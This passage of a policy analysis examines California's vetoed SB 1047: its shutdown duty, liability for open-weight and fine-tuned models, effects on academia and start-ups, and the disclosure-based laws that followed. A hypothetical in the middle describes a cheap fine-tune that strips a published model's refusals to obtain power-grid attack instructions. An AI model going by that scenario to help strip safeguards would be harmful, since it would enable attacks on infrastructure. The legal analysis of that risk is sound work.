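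The better reading favoured developers, who would not have needed the ability to shut down copies outside their control. The June amendments classed an unmodified copy as a derivative, and the shutdown requirement covered only derivatives that the developer controlled. "A covered model" presumably meant the original on the developer's own machines. The law firm Orrick (2024), summarising the bill on 19 July, likewise described court-ordered shutdowns as applying to models or derivatives "controlled by developers". Brookings still thought the wording could have caused confusion, and declined to call Fei-Fei Li's "kill switch" warning a clear misrepresentation. The word "any" could also have made the requirement too weak, since a developer that could stop only its training run might have claimed to meet it.

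Wiener defended the provision in this form. On 1 July he wrote that a recent amendment had made the limit "crystal clear", although for open models the text was arguably less clear than in early June. Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote to him on 7 August objecting to the bill, including its shutdown provision. Wiener replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that she had described the provision inaccurately, and that the bill was clear that a developer was no longer responsible for shutting down a model it had open-sourced. He was right about the intention, but the text in print did not yet state it clearly.

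The August amendments limited the shutdown duty to covered models and derivatives "controlled by a developer" and changed "any" to "all". A developer therefore had to be able to shut down every copy it controlled, but not copies outside its control. The bill did not define control, so a court might have had to decide whether Meta controlled a copy that a cloud company ran for paying customers under a contract Meta could cancel.

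Some downloaded models could have been shut down under the bill. If a customer used as much computing power as it takes to train a covered model, the operator of the computing cluster would have had to be able to shut down the machines on which that customer trained or ran models. This would not have affected a start-up running a downloaded model on a few rented chips.

California's legislators later considered an AI bill with a weaker rule. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would only have to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control.

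### Duties that applied to copies outside the developer's control

The shutdown provision drew most of the attention, but other duties mattered more to a company that published its weights. In the California Legislature's enrolled text, some duties were limited to copies the developer controlled and others were not:

| Duty | Did it extend to copies the developer no longer controlled? |
|---|---|
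| Be able to carry out a full shutdown | No |
| Protect against theft, misuse and unsafe modification | Apparently not |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Apparently not |
| Test for critical harms, including after modification by others | Yes |
| Take reasonable care over safeguards | Yes |
| Take reasonable care that harms can be traced to the model | Yes, "to the extent reasonably possible" |
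| Not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes |

The drafters evidently knew how to exclude copies outside a developer's control, but chose not to do so in the rules on testing, safeguards and release. That choice makes sense if the aim is to prevent catastrophes, because an attacker would prefer a copy that nobody supervises. It also meant that the August change to the shutdown provision did not remove the main difficulty for open-weight developers.

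Tracing harm illustrates that difficulty. A company that hosts its model can record which account made each request, but one that publishes the weights has no such records. It could try to build a recognisable mark into the model's output, but a user with the weights might be able to remove it. The bill allowed for this by requiring tracing only as far as was reasonably possible. The duty to take reasonable care over safeguards had no such phrase, so the developer would have had to rely on the word "reasonable" for any similar allowance.

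### Who answered for a modified copy

In the spring drafts, a copy of a model remained a "derivative model" no matter how much further training it received, and the original developer kept the duties. Brookings, which thought critics had misrepresented much of the bill, considered this a real problem with the 16 May text. If one company had published a covered model and another had used twice the original amount of computing power to train it further on material about cyberattacks, the first company would still have been responsible for the result.

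The April text also required the original developer to set "reasonable requirements" for people who made derivatives, to prevent catastrophic misuse. That is hard to reconcile with the bill's own definition of an open-source model as one that anyone may freely modify and redistribute. The June amendments removed this obligation.

They also set how much fine-tuning it took before the original developer was no longer responsible for a modified copy. The table gives that amount for two sizes of model.

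| Text | Rule | Model trained with 10^26 operations | Model trained with 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April and 16 May | No limit | Never | Never |
| 5 June | More than 25% of the original computing power | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 20 June | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Enrolled bill | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million | 3 × 10^25, if that costs enough | 3 × 10^25, if that costs enough |

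The change on 20 June made little difference for a model just above the bill's threshold, but for a model ten times larger, it cut the amount of fine-tuning that the original developer was responsible for by almost 90%. The people most likely to worry Meta's lawyers were those who would misuse a model deliberately. They would have used far less computing power than any of these limits, so the limits did little to reduce developers' liability for deliberate misuse.

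The $10 million minimum retraining cost, added in August, did not help the companies that published models and could have hurt them. If computing became cheap enough for 3 × 10^25 operations to cost $5 million, someone could retrain a model on that scale without becoming its responsible developer. Either the original developer would then have remained responsible or nobody would have been.

Before 20 June, the bill exempted derivatives from most of its requirements, and its definition of a derivative didn't require that somebody else own it. The Assembly committee's staff realised that a company could copy its own model onto different hardware and claim that the copy was exempt. They closed this loophole by making developers responsible for both "covered models and covered model derivatives". The new wording covered copies held by other people as well as the company's own.

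The Chamber of Progress, a trade association, made almost the opposite complaint to LeCun's. It told the committee that the bill favored the largest existing models and anything built on them, and would therefore lead to fewer new models from smaller competitors. If so, the bill would have increased demand for open weights, since building on a published model would have carried fewer legal duties than training a new one, but this would have helped only if large companies kept publishing their weights.

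### A $50,000 fine-tune

Suppose a company trains a covered model using $150 million of computing power and publishes the weights. The model normally refuses to help with cyberattacks. Someone spends $50,000 on fine-tuning that removes the refusals, gets precise instructions from the model for attacking California's power grid, and uses them to do $600 million of damage.

According to Brookings, committed individuals could already remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Even a budget of $50,000, more than 20,000 times that amount, would buy only 5 × 10^22 operations at one dollar per 10^18 operations. That is one six-hundredth of the bill's threshold for fine-tuning, so an attacker with that budget would have had no duties as a developer under SB 1047, though other laws would apply.

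The original company might first argue that the altered copy was not a "covered model derivative", relying on the apparent drafting error that left out cheap fine-tunes. At the same computing price, the definition in the enrolled bill included only fine-tunes costing between $10 million and $30 million, so a $50,000 fine-tune would fall well outside it. If the price of computing fell by more than two-thirds, even the largest of these fine-tunes would cost less than $10 million, and none would qualify.

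This probably would not have saved the company, for several reasons:

- The definition also included any copy "combined with other software". Nobody can run a model without software, and an attacker would probably connect it to hacking tools as well.
- The altered copy was still the product of more than 10^26 operations of training at a cost above $100 million. The state could argue that it met the main definition of a covered model, and that the company that did the original training was its developer.
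- The company had duties concerning the model it published, whatever the legal status of later copies. Its safety protocol had to describe in detail how its tests assessed "the risks associated with post-training modifications". The bill's definition of such modifications expressly included removing safeguards.

The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model and gives no minimum cost. This description would have given a judge some support for closing the gap.

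The state would next have to show that the original model "materially enabled" the attack. This would be fairly easy if the fine-tuning only removed refusals, because the model's ability to help attack a power grid would have come from the company's $150 million training run rather than the attacker's $50,000 of fine-tuning. Without that ability, the attack would not have happened.

The answer could change if the attacker supplied the knowledge. Suppose the fine-tuning data included stolen plans of the grid and working attack code, and a much smaller model trained on the same data would have produced equally good instructions. The company would then have a strong defence, because the attacker could have done the damage without the covered model. The bill gave no rule for dividing responsibility in intermediate cases, where the covered model produced better instructions from the stolen data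 than a small model could.

Even if the model enabled the harm, the company would be liable only if it had broken one of the bill's rules. Much would depend on how it tested the model. If it tested only the version that refuses dangerous requests, it almost certainly broke the law, because it ignored that anyone could remove the refusals for a few dollars. If it removed the refusals itself before release, had specialists try to plan attacks with the modified model, and found that the model added little to public information, it probably took reasonable care, even if an attacker later got more out of the model than the specialists had.

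If those specialists found that the model would greatly help an attacker once its refusals were removed, the company could perhaps still offer it through a website, where it could monitor users and close accounts. But the bill would have barred the company from publishing the weights if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The company could try to make the weights safer, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data, but retraining a model of this size might cost another $150 million.

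### Disclaimers in open-source licences

Open-source licences usually provide software "as is" and disclaim liability for any damage it causes. Some go further, such as Meta's licence for Llama 3, which required users to indemnify Meta (cover its losses) if a third party brought a claim arising from their use of the model.

Section 22606(c)(1) of the enrolled bill voided contract terms that waived or shifted liability for violating the bill. It expressly covered contracts of adhesion, standard contracts that one side writes and the other can only accept or reject. Most open-source licences fit that description. The clause was not in the 5 June text, so it cannot have prompted LeCun's first posts.

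The clause would have changed very little for ordinary disclaimers. It concerned only liability for violations of SB 1047, so a developer could still have disclaimed liability for lost business or corrupted files. Even without the clause, the disclaimers would not have protected the developer from a suit under the bill. Only the Attorney General could bring one, and neither the Attorney General nor the people whose electricity failed had agreed to the licence.

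The clause would have mattered more for indemnities. Without it, Meta might have asked a large company that built a product on Llama to cover any SB 1047 liability arising from that product. The clause would have ruled this out, even if that company was better placed to notice misuse by its own customers. It would have stopped powerful developers from passing their legal duties to small users, but it would also have removed one way for a publisher of free weights to manage its risk. That loss is limited because an indemnity is worth only what the other party can pay, and a person who attacks a power grid is unlikely to have $600 million.

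Licence terms that prohibit dangerous uses would have remained valid, since they do not waive or shift the developer's liability. But they would have done little to show that the developer had taken reasonable care. Bengio wrote that for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, compliance would have to be more than a "trivial box-checking exercise", such as banning illegal activity in the terms of service.

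### How strong was the deterrent?

SB 1047 would not have banned open-weight models in general, but it could have prevented the release of particular ones. Anyone could have published a model below the thresholds without any duties under the bill, and publishing a larger one would have been legal if the risk was reasonable. In his July letter, Wiener rejected the claim that the bill could work as a de facto ban, and he was right that it was not a general ban. But his statement that it did "nothing to stifle" open-source development was too strong.

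He also pointed to provisions meant to help open source. One created an advisory committee, whose tasks under the June text included writing testing guidelines for open models that lacked dangerous capabilities and advising on tax credits for developers of open models too small for the bill to cover. Neither task would have helped a company deciding whether to publish a covered model, and the enrolled bill dropped the committee. Another provision, which the enrolled bill kept, gave the open-source community only one of the nine seats on the Board of Frontier Models.

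Bengio gave a more candid defence. He said he was a lifelong supporter of open source but did not consider it an end in itself. He gave the example of an open model that people were using, against the developer's terms, to generate child pornography on a massive scale. Nobody could withdraw the model once it was released. He argued that a democratic process should decide how much risk to accept, not "whichever AI company is most reckless or overconfident". Fortune noted that Wiener's office had facilitated the article.

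The example supports Bengio's point that publication is irreversible, but it is a weaker argument for SB 1047, which did not cover that kind of harm. His argument also implies that LeCun's prediction was partly right, since a law that makes companies think harder before an irreversible release will presumably stop some releases. Bengio thought this was desirable for sufficiently dangerous models. LeCun did not expect models to become that dangerous soon, so he mainly saw the drawbacks of stopping releases.

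Brookings acknowledged that the bill would make open-source AI more difficult if a jury found that releasing a dangerous model without restrictions was not reasonable care. It called this possible, but said the effect mattered only if existing tort law did not already impose a similar standard. Courts have not settled whether developers owe a duty to victims of crimes committed by strangers, so nobody can say how much the bill would have added to the existing deterrent.

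Its strength would also have depended on how likely the company thought a disaster was. In the power-grid example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of having to pay $600 million has an expected cost of $600,000, which is trivial compared with a $150 million training run. At 1 in 20, the expected cost is $30 million, and a company that gives its model away has no revenue from selling it to offset that. If LeCun was right that the catastrophes were science fiction, the first figure is closer to the truth. But a company's lawyers might have been more cautious than its chief scientist, especially before any court had ruled on what reasonable care meant for published weights.

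The bill would have most strongly deterred the open release of models that were above its thresholds and clearly useful to attackers once someone removed their refusals. For a large model that did well in serious tests, it would have added costs and some legal uncertainty, but no obvious reason to keep the weights secret. "Essentially kill" would have been accurate only if nearly all important open models belonged to the first group, or if companies were too afraid of the law to find out which group theirs belonged to.

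### Open-weight releases since the veto

Developers have continued to publish large models. The French company Mistral released the weights of a trillion-parameter model in October 2026 (*Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, The Next Web, October 2026). Amazon released Ergo on 1 December and promoted it as an American alternative to Chinese open models, according to *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026).

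The Chinese company Moonshot took a precaution relevant to the $50,000 example when it removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026), Moonshot released the new model on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November.

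If a developer removes material from a model's training data, an attacker cannot restore that knowledge just by training away refusals. The attacker would have to find the material and teach it to the model. But the filtered model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor, so the protection was only partial. Under SB 1047, a developer in Moonshot's position could have cited the filtering as evidence of reasonable care. The state could have replied that the developer knew how capable the model remained when it published the weights.

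Wiener said the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. But a judgment would have been harder to enforce against a company with few assets in the United States. The bill might therefore have discouraged Meta from releasing open models more than it discouraged Moonshot, leaving Americans with more foreign open models and fewer domestic ones.

Meta has become more selective about releasing model weights. It published the weights of Llama 4 models in April 2025, but that July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited new safety concerns in a public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, and wrote that the company would need to be careful about what it open sourced.

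None of this tests LeCun's prediction, because no company made these decisions under SB 1047. Mistral and Amazon might still have published their models under the bill, or their lawyers might have objected. Moonshot filtered its data without the bill, so its example cannot show that the bill would have led others to do so. Zuckerberg announced Meta's more cautious approach ten months after the veto, but if Newsom had signed the bill, its critics would probably have blamed it for that change.

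## Would the bill have chilled research at universities and start-ups?

Critics made two claims about research and often confused them. The direct claim was that SB 1047 would have imposed legal duties on universities and start-ups. LeCun made the indirect claim that large companies would stop publishing their models' weights, which would hurt the researchers and start-ups that build on them. Little of the direct claim still applied after the amendments of 5 June, but the indirect claim is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on whom the bill regulated.

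### Who would have had duties

Under the enrolled bill, a university or start-up became a developer only if it used computing power worth more than $100 million to train one model, or more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered one. Brookings thought the claim that the bill directly applied to small businesses, start-ups and academics was potentially the most widespread misrepresentation of the bill. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) predicted a "death knell" for academic AI but conceded that academic models fell below the threshold. She worried that universities would cross it if they received a larger share of the investment in AI.

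This worry has some basis, because the California Legislature's enrolled text required developers to measure training cost by the average market price of cloud computing, not the price they paid. Suppose a chip company let a university use its machines for free, and a research team there trained a model that would have cost $120 million at market prices. The team would have become the developer of a covered model despite paying nothing for the computing. But the model could be as dangerous as a company's, so it is hard to see why the university should have been exempt from testing it.

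The bill might not have applied to public universities. A developer had to be a "person", and the bill's list of persons ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". The University of California, a state institution, could have argued that this wording excluded it. The state could have replied that the university's governing board is legally a corporation, and the list includes corporations. Private universities such as Stanford and Caltech could not have made the university's argument.

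The duties on operators of computing clusters would have been even less likely to apply to a university. They covered only clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. Running at full speed, a cluster of that size could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days. Building one in 2024 would have taken tens of thousands of the best AI chips, far more than universities had.

Start-ups are a less clear case. At a town hall event where he announced the $100 million cost test, Wiener said, "We're not looking to cover startups" (Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*). He made a stronger claim in August, writing in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that the bill "does not apply to startups or smaller companies". But the bill had no exemption for start-ups. Its test was based on the cost of a model, regardless of the age, size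 or revenue of the company that trained it. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) were more accurate in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, where they wrote that such costs were out of reach for "all but the largest startups".

Wiener's later AI law, SB 53, does take a company's size into account. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments raised the revenue threshold for a "large frontier developer" from $100 million to $500 million. A start-up with huge investments and no revenue would fall below that threshold, but SB 1047 could have covered it.

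Andreessen Horowitz argued that the $100 million threshold was "largely meaningless" because even early-stage AI start-ups routinely had training costs above it. It pointed out that many of them, including several it had funded, had raised well over $100 million. But the threshold applied only to the cost of the computing power used to train one model. A company that has raised $150 million also has to pay its staff, run experiments and serve its customers, so it is unlikely to spend more than $100 million on a single training run, though a start-up that has raised $1 billion might well do so.

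Lovely asked how a start-up could afford a model of unprecedented cost but not basic safety practices. That is a fair reply about compliance, since testing, audits and lawyers would add 5% to the cost of the cheapest covered model if they cost $5 million. It is less convincing about damages, which had no cap, because an award of $600 million would hurt Meta but could destroy a start-up.

### Did modifying a model make someone a developer?

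Andreessen Horowitz also claimed that the bill would apply to everyone who modified a covered model, however slightly, because the definition of a covered model derivative included copies with modifications other than fine-tuning and set no threshold for them. The firm described the definition correctly, but the bill would not have applied to everyone who made such a modification.

The term "covered model derivative" describes a model, but the duties in section 22603 fell on a "developer", which the enrolled bill defined as a person who performs the "initial training" of a covered model. This could mean training a model from the start or fine-tuning an existing one, but only above the bill's thresholds. A graduate student who connected a covered model to a search engine would have created a derivative without becoming a developer.

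Andrew Ng made a similar claim in *AI's Cloudy Path to Zero Emissions*, where he wrote that the bill imposed complex reporting requirements on developers who fine-tune models. By then the bill's published text included a computing threshold for fine-tuning, and very few people who fine-tune models come near it.

The bill may have protected the many researchers who use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a technique that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting those weights, so LoRA seemed to fall outside the definition, as Nick Moran pointed out in a comment on a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. If so, nobody could have become a developer under the bill by using LoRA, even with a budget of $50 million.

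Moran did not find this reassuring, because the original developer would have remained responsible for the result. He thought no company could test for every possible modification, and that the bill therefore "effectively outlaws" releasing a covered model's weights unless courts ignored the rules on derivatives. That goes too far, since the bill required reasonable care, not a test of every variant. But he had noticed that every exemption for people who modify models left more responsibility with the company that published them, which gave that company more reason not to publish. The exemptions are therefore the best answer to the direct claim, but they also strengthen the indirect one.

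### Would growth in computing power have brought in start-ups?

Andreessen Horowitz predicted that the thresholds would soon cover "a large number of startups". It wrote that at least three existing models exceeded the threshold, up from none 16 months earlier, and that the number would probably at least triple within a year.

The three models were Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and, by estimate, OpenAI's GPT-4. The firm had compared them with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold for fine-tuning a model that was already covered. But the companies had trained these models from scratch, so the relevant threshold was 10^26, which none was known to exceed. All three came from very large or very well-funded companies.

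The firm's other figures have a similar problem. It noted that fewer than 10 models had used more than 10^23 operations in 2021, and more than 40 in 2023. But at one dollar per 10^18 operations, 10^23 operations cost only about $100,000, a thousandth of the bill's cost threshold. The growth shows that many more organisations could afford a $100,000 model.

The firm also cited Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. This works against its forecast, because if computing gets cheaper, a start-up can reach 10^26 operations for less money and stay below $100 million. The table assumes that the price of computing halves every two years and that the largest models start at 3 × 10^25 operations and grow by a factor of 4.1 a year, the growth rate the firm cited. It does not account for inflation.

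| Year | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys | Size of the largest models | Cost of training one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $100 million | 1 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | $30 million |
| 2026 | $50 million | 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | $250 million |
| 2028 | $25 million | 4 × 10^26 | 8.5 × 10^27 | $2.1 billion |

On these assumptions, the largest models pass both thresholds by 2026, but their developers are spending hundreds of millions of dollars on each. A start-up that trains a model with 10^26 operations in 2028 pays $25 million, so it remains outside the bill. The firm compared the thresholds with the export controls of the 1990s, whose limits for "supercomputers" would cover today's smartphones. Those limits measured only performance, and adding a requirement that the device cost as much as a supercomputer would have excluded phones.

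The number of start-ups covered would therefore have depended mainly on how many could raise enough to spend $100 million on one model, and that number could have grown. Developers seldom publish what their largest models cost to train, so counts of models above 10^26 operations are based largely on outside estimates. Such counts would also overstate the bill's reach if some of those models cost less than $100 million.

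### LeCun's indirect argument

For the bill to damage research in the way LeCun predicted, several things had to be true:

1. Fear of liability would lead large companies to withhold the weights of covered models.
2. Researchers and start-ups could not get comparable weights elsewhere.
3. Their work required weights from models of that size, so that smaller open models or paid access to closed ones would not do.

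The bill would probably have stopped the release of at least some models. Aaronson effectively accepted this in a reply to Moran (*In Support of SB 1047*). He imagined a company publishing a model that it knows could help start a pandemic once someone removes the safeguards. If liability stopped that release, he wrote, this was "not an unintended byproduct but the intended effect". But Aaronson was defending the loss of a very dangerous model, while LeCun was predicting the loss of nearly all of them.

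On the second point, the bill would have left many alternatives. Companies could have kept publishing models below the thresholds without any duties, and nobody could have recalled the weights already in circulation. The R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California Bill SB 1047*, which opposed the bill, acknowledged that it "would not ban any existing open-source model" but predicted a gradual phasing out of open-source AI near the frontier. In this more careful version of LeCun's claim, universities would have kept the models they had, but these would have fallen further and further behind the ones companies were selling.

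The third point matters most, and the evidence for it is mostly testimony. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, wrote that open models lower barriers for academic institutions, researchers and start-ups, and make it easier for outsiders to test models. The R Street letter said such models had been essential to safety research and interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. This is credible because a researcher who wants to trace how a model produces an answer has to read and change the numbers inside the model, which an ordinary paid service does not allow.

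That shows researchers need open weights, but not that they need weights from models costing over $100 million. Llama 3.1-405B, one of the largest open models of 2024, has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. Without a compressed version, a laboratory would need at least 11 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to load the model. Many academic groups would choose a smaller model for that reason alone. Some research does require the largest models, especially research on abilities or dangers that smaller ones lack. This includes much of the safety research the bill's supporters wanted.

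The protesting start-ups' argument had a similar gap. Cole Roberts, who ran the healthcare company Tulip Trials, told Newsom that the company could not do its work without open-source AI and that the bill "kills that opportunity". But every open model known in September 2024 was below the bill's threshold, so the company was evidently managing without a covered model. It might have wanted one later to keep up with competitors.

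The AI Alliance, a group backed by Meta and IBM, warned more plausibly that the bill would limit start-ups' access to advanced models and increase their reliance on proprietary systems. These start-ups would pay another company for access, have less control over the model and risk price increases. Some might fail as a result, but LeCun's prediction that AI start-ups "will just die" depends on most of them being unable to switch to proprietary systems.

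Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of Nous Research, wrote that his company had begun moving its corporate offices out of California because of SB 1047. Leaving the state would not have helped start-ups if Meta had stopped publishing its largest models, because companies in Texas would have lost them too.

### Where academics stood

Many academics opposed the bill, and most of their arguments were about open models. CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's news site, reported a statement against it signed by faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students at seven University of California campuses, and by postdocs and graduate students at Stanford and the University of Southern California. They feared that companies would release fewer open models, "to the detriment of research" in CalChamber's summary. They also called AI risk forecasting unscientific and thought the bill's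 near-term exemptions for open-weight models were insufficient. CalChamber was campaigning against the bill, and its article still said that developers had to make a "positive safety determination", a term the legislature had dropped in April.

The Caltech researchers objected instead to how much confidence in a model's safety they thought the bill demanded, but Brookings thought they had misread "reasonable assurance". Li argued that students, who already had much less data and computing power than large companies, would have fewer open-weight models to study. Lovely pointed out that Li's article did not mention that Andreessen Horowitz had recently backed her billion-dollar start-up. That is a reason to check her claims carefully, but it doesn't make her argument about students wrong.

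The *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto the bill listed 228 signatures by mid-September, though at least four people appear twice. LeCun signed with his professorship at New York University and did not mention Meta. Only 21 of the entries give a university, and about half of those are from students or other non-faculty. Most of the other entries are from founders, executives, engineers and investors. The academics included well-known researchers such as Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia of Berkeley and Surya Ganguli of Stanford. Gonzalez wrote that the bill would kill open-source development that was essential to AI research, "including work on AI safety".

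William Wang, a professor at UC Santa Barbara, wrote in a comment on the letter that the bill would divert resources from core academic programmes at the University of California. That claim is difficult to connect to the bill. The closest provision is the plan for CalCompute, which would have been placed within the university if possible, but that plan depended on separate funding.

Bengio and Hinton, however, supported the bill in their August letter, which they signed with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who founded Creative Commons, which provides licences for sharing creative work freely. They called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Aaronson, who had just returned to academia after two years at OpenAI, also supported it.

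LeCun claimed that an "overwhelming majority" of AI scientists agreed with him. None of these letters can show that, because people choose whether to sign and the signers don't represent their field. The two researchers who shared the Turing Award with him both disagreed. Lovely reported that statewide polls found strong support for the bill, and even stronger support among tech workers, but most tech workers are not AI scientists. Some supporters were just as careless. Aaronson wrote that "hundreds of the top scientific experts" were on his side, without giving a count. The public statements show that the profession was divided, and LeCun had no good basis for saying that nearly all AI scientists agreed with him.

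### CalCompute and the adjustable threshold

Wiener presented CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, as evidence that the bill promoted innovation as well as safety. Mozilla applauded CalCompute, though it had other concerns about the bill. After the amendments, another coalition of opponents complained that CalCompute had become "a mere feasibility study" (R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*). That was nearly true, because the enrolled bill provided only for a plan for the cluster.

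A working CalCompute cluster would have helped academics, who often lack the computing power to run large models even when the weights are free. But it could not have replaced weights that a company withheld. To train a comparable model, a university would have needed at least $100 million of computing time for a single run, probably displacing many other projects. The university would then have had all the duties of a developer of a covered model. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, again provides for a CalCompute consortium.

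Officials could have done more to address LeCun's indirect argument by using their power to revise the computing threshold. Andreessen Horowitz had complained that the July text gave officials unchecked discretion over the threshold. The enrolled bill required the Government Operations Agency to consider advice from academics and the open-source community, among others. The Board of Frontier Models, which had to approve any change, would have had two academic members. Raising the threshold to 10^27 operations would have let Meta publish models costing up to about $1 billion at 2024 prices without any duties under the bill.

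However, the agency would have had to set the threshold so that it applied to models posing a significant risk of critical harm. It could not have exempted a dangerous model just because researchers would find it useful. The new thresholds would also have applied only from 2027, too late to help a company deciding in 2025 or 2026 whether to publish its weights.

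## Was the bill premature, as LeCun argued?

If SB 1047 made large companies hesitate before publishing a model, that was a real drawback, and whether it was worth accepting depends on how soon such models could be dangerous. LeCun thought the danger was remote. He said so most clearly on 11 September 2024, in his post about the "distorted view" of the bill's supporters. The post responded to a letter that AI company employees had released two days earlier.

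Around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed the letter, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The signers also included Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team on controlling highly capable AI, and Rob Keele, the head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI. They believed that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks" and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for those risks and adopt reasonable safeguards.

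In the reply VentureBeat quoted, LeCun disputed only the forecast, including the signers' faith in "their ability to make fast progress". He did not argue that the tests were impossible or that safeguards would fail. Some signers came from Meta, and in their case at least, he was well placed to judge how far ahead the company was.

Neither side gave a date, but the bill roughly implied one, since its audits and penalties would have begun in 2026. The committee staff estimated that no model in June 2024 was large enough to be covered, so the drafters were writing for the models of 2026 and later. If LeCun's forecast held only until the end of 2025, it was not a good reason to reject the bill.

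### Newsom's veto message

Governor Newsom's reasons for vetoing the bill only partly overlapped with LeCun's. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) called AI "a technology still in its infancy", worried about curtailing innovation, and wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. This objection is close to the distinction LeCun and Ng drew between applications and technology.

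Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered too few models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". The bill's text supports his point, because the cost threshold would have excluded a cheap but dangerous model until the legislature acted. But a law that covered cheap models would have reached the start-ups and universities that LeCun wanted to protect.

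Newsom also disagreed with LeCun about the risk. He wrote that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view of "those who say there's no problem here to solve".

Newsom's veto message does not mention open source or liability. Its closest remark is that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", which leaves open whether a careless developer counts as a bad actor. Newsom may have had LeCun's warnings in mind, but the message is not evidence that he accepted them.

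In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Those criticisms are compatible, since a law can be too strict with harmless large models while missing dangerous small ones. Wiener's stronger complaint was that Newsom's office had not offered this input while there was still time to change the bill.

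In 2025, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection interpreted the veto as a response to an "evidence dilemma". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that governments facing this dilemma may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. This is a better argument for calling SB 1047 premature than LeCun's because it doesn't depend on AI advancing slowly. Fast progress makes early rules more likely to be wrong, although it also makes waiting more dangerous.

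### What became law instead

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on regulating the most advanced AI. Tech Policy Press criticised their report for having no substantive discussion of liability, and predicted that liability bills would probably stall until at least 2026. The laws that followed rely on disclosure.

Wiener wrote SB 53, a California law that Newsom signed in September 2025 and that took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and must follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they must alert law enforcement within 24 hours if an incident presents an imminent threat.

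A large developer that fails to publish or report, or that breaks its own framework, can owe up to $1 million per incident, according to Monitor Daily's *Who's Monitoring the Monster?*. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis (2025). *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the bill had lost safety and liability provisions, and that lawmakers weakened it after the tech industry lobbied them.

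The penalty does not compensate anybody. Under SB 1047, the careless company in the power-grid example risked a penalty of up to $15 million, plus damages. Under SB 53, it would owe at most $1 million for a single violation, and possibly nothing if it had promised very little in its framework. Victims could still sue it for negligence.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and Illinois laws, and all three centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Under the final version of the act, a developer can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties are for failing to disclose or report, or for making false statements, and do not depend on how much damage a model did.

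California's SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires the Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary. Under the law's text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to undergo an audit, and missing one of the standards does not by itself create liability.

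SB 813 could still influence who pays after an accident. If a victim sues, an audit performed under one of the standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could therefore cite a good audit in defense against a negligence claim, but a jury could still find against the developer. SB 1047 gave almost the same weight to the factors it listed for judging reasonable care.

Newsom signed **AB 1405** on the same day. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), it creates a public registry of AI auditors by 2029 and sets standards for their independence. Its duties fall on the auditors.

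| Law | What a developer can owe a penalty for | Payment for harm | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
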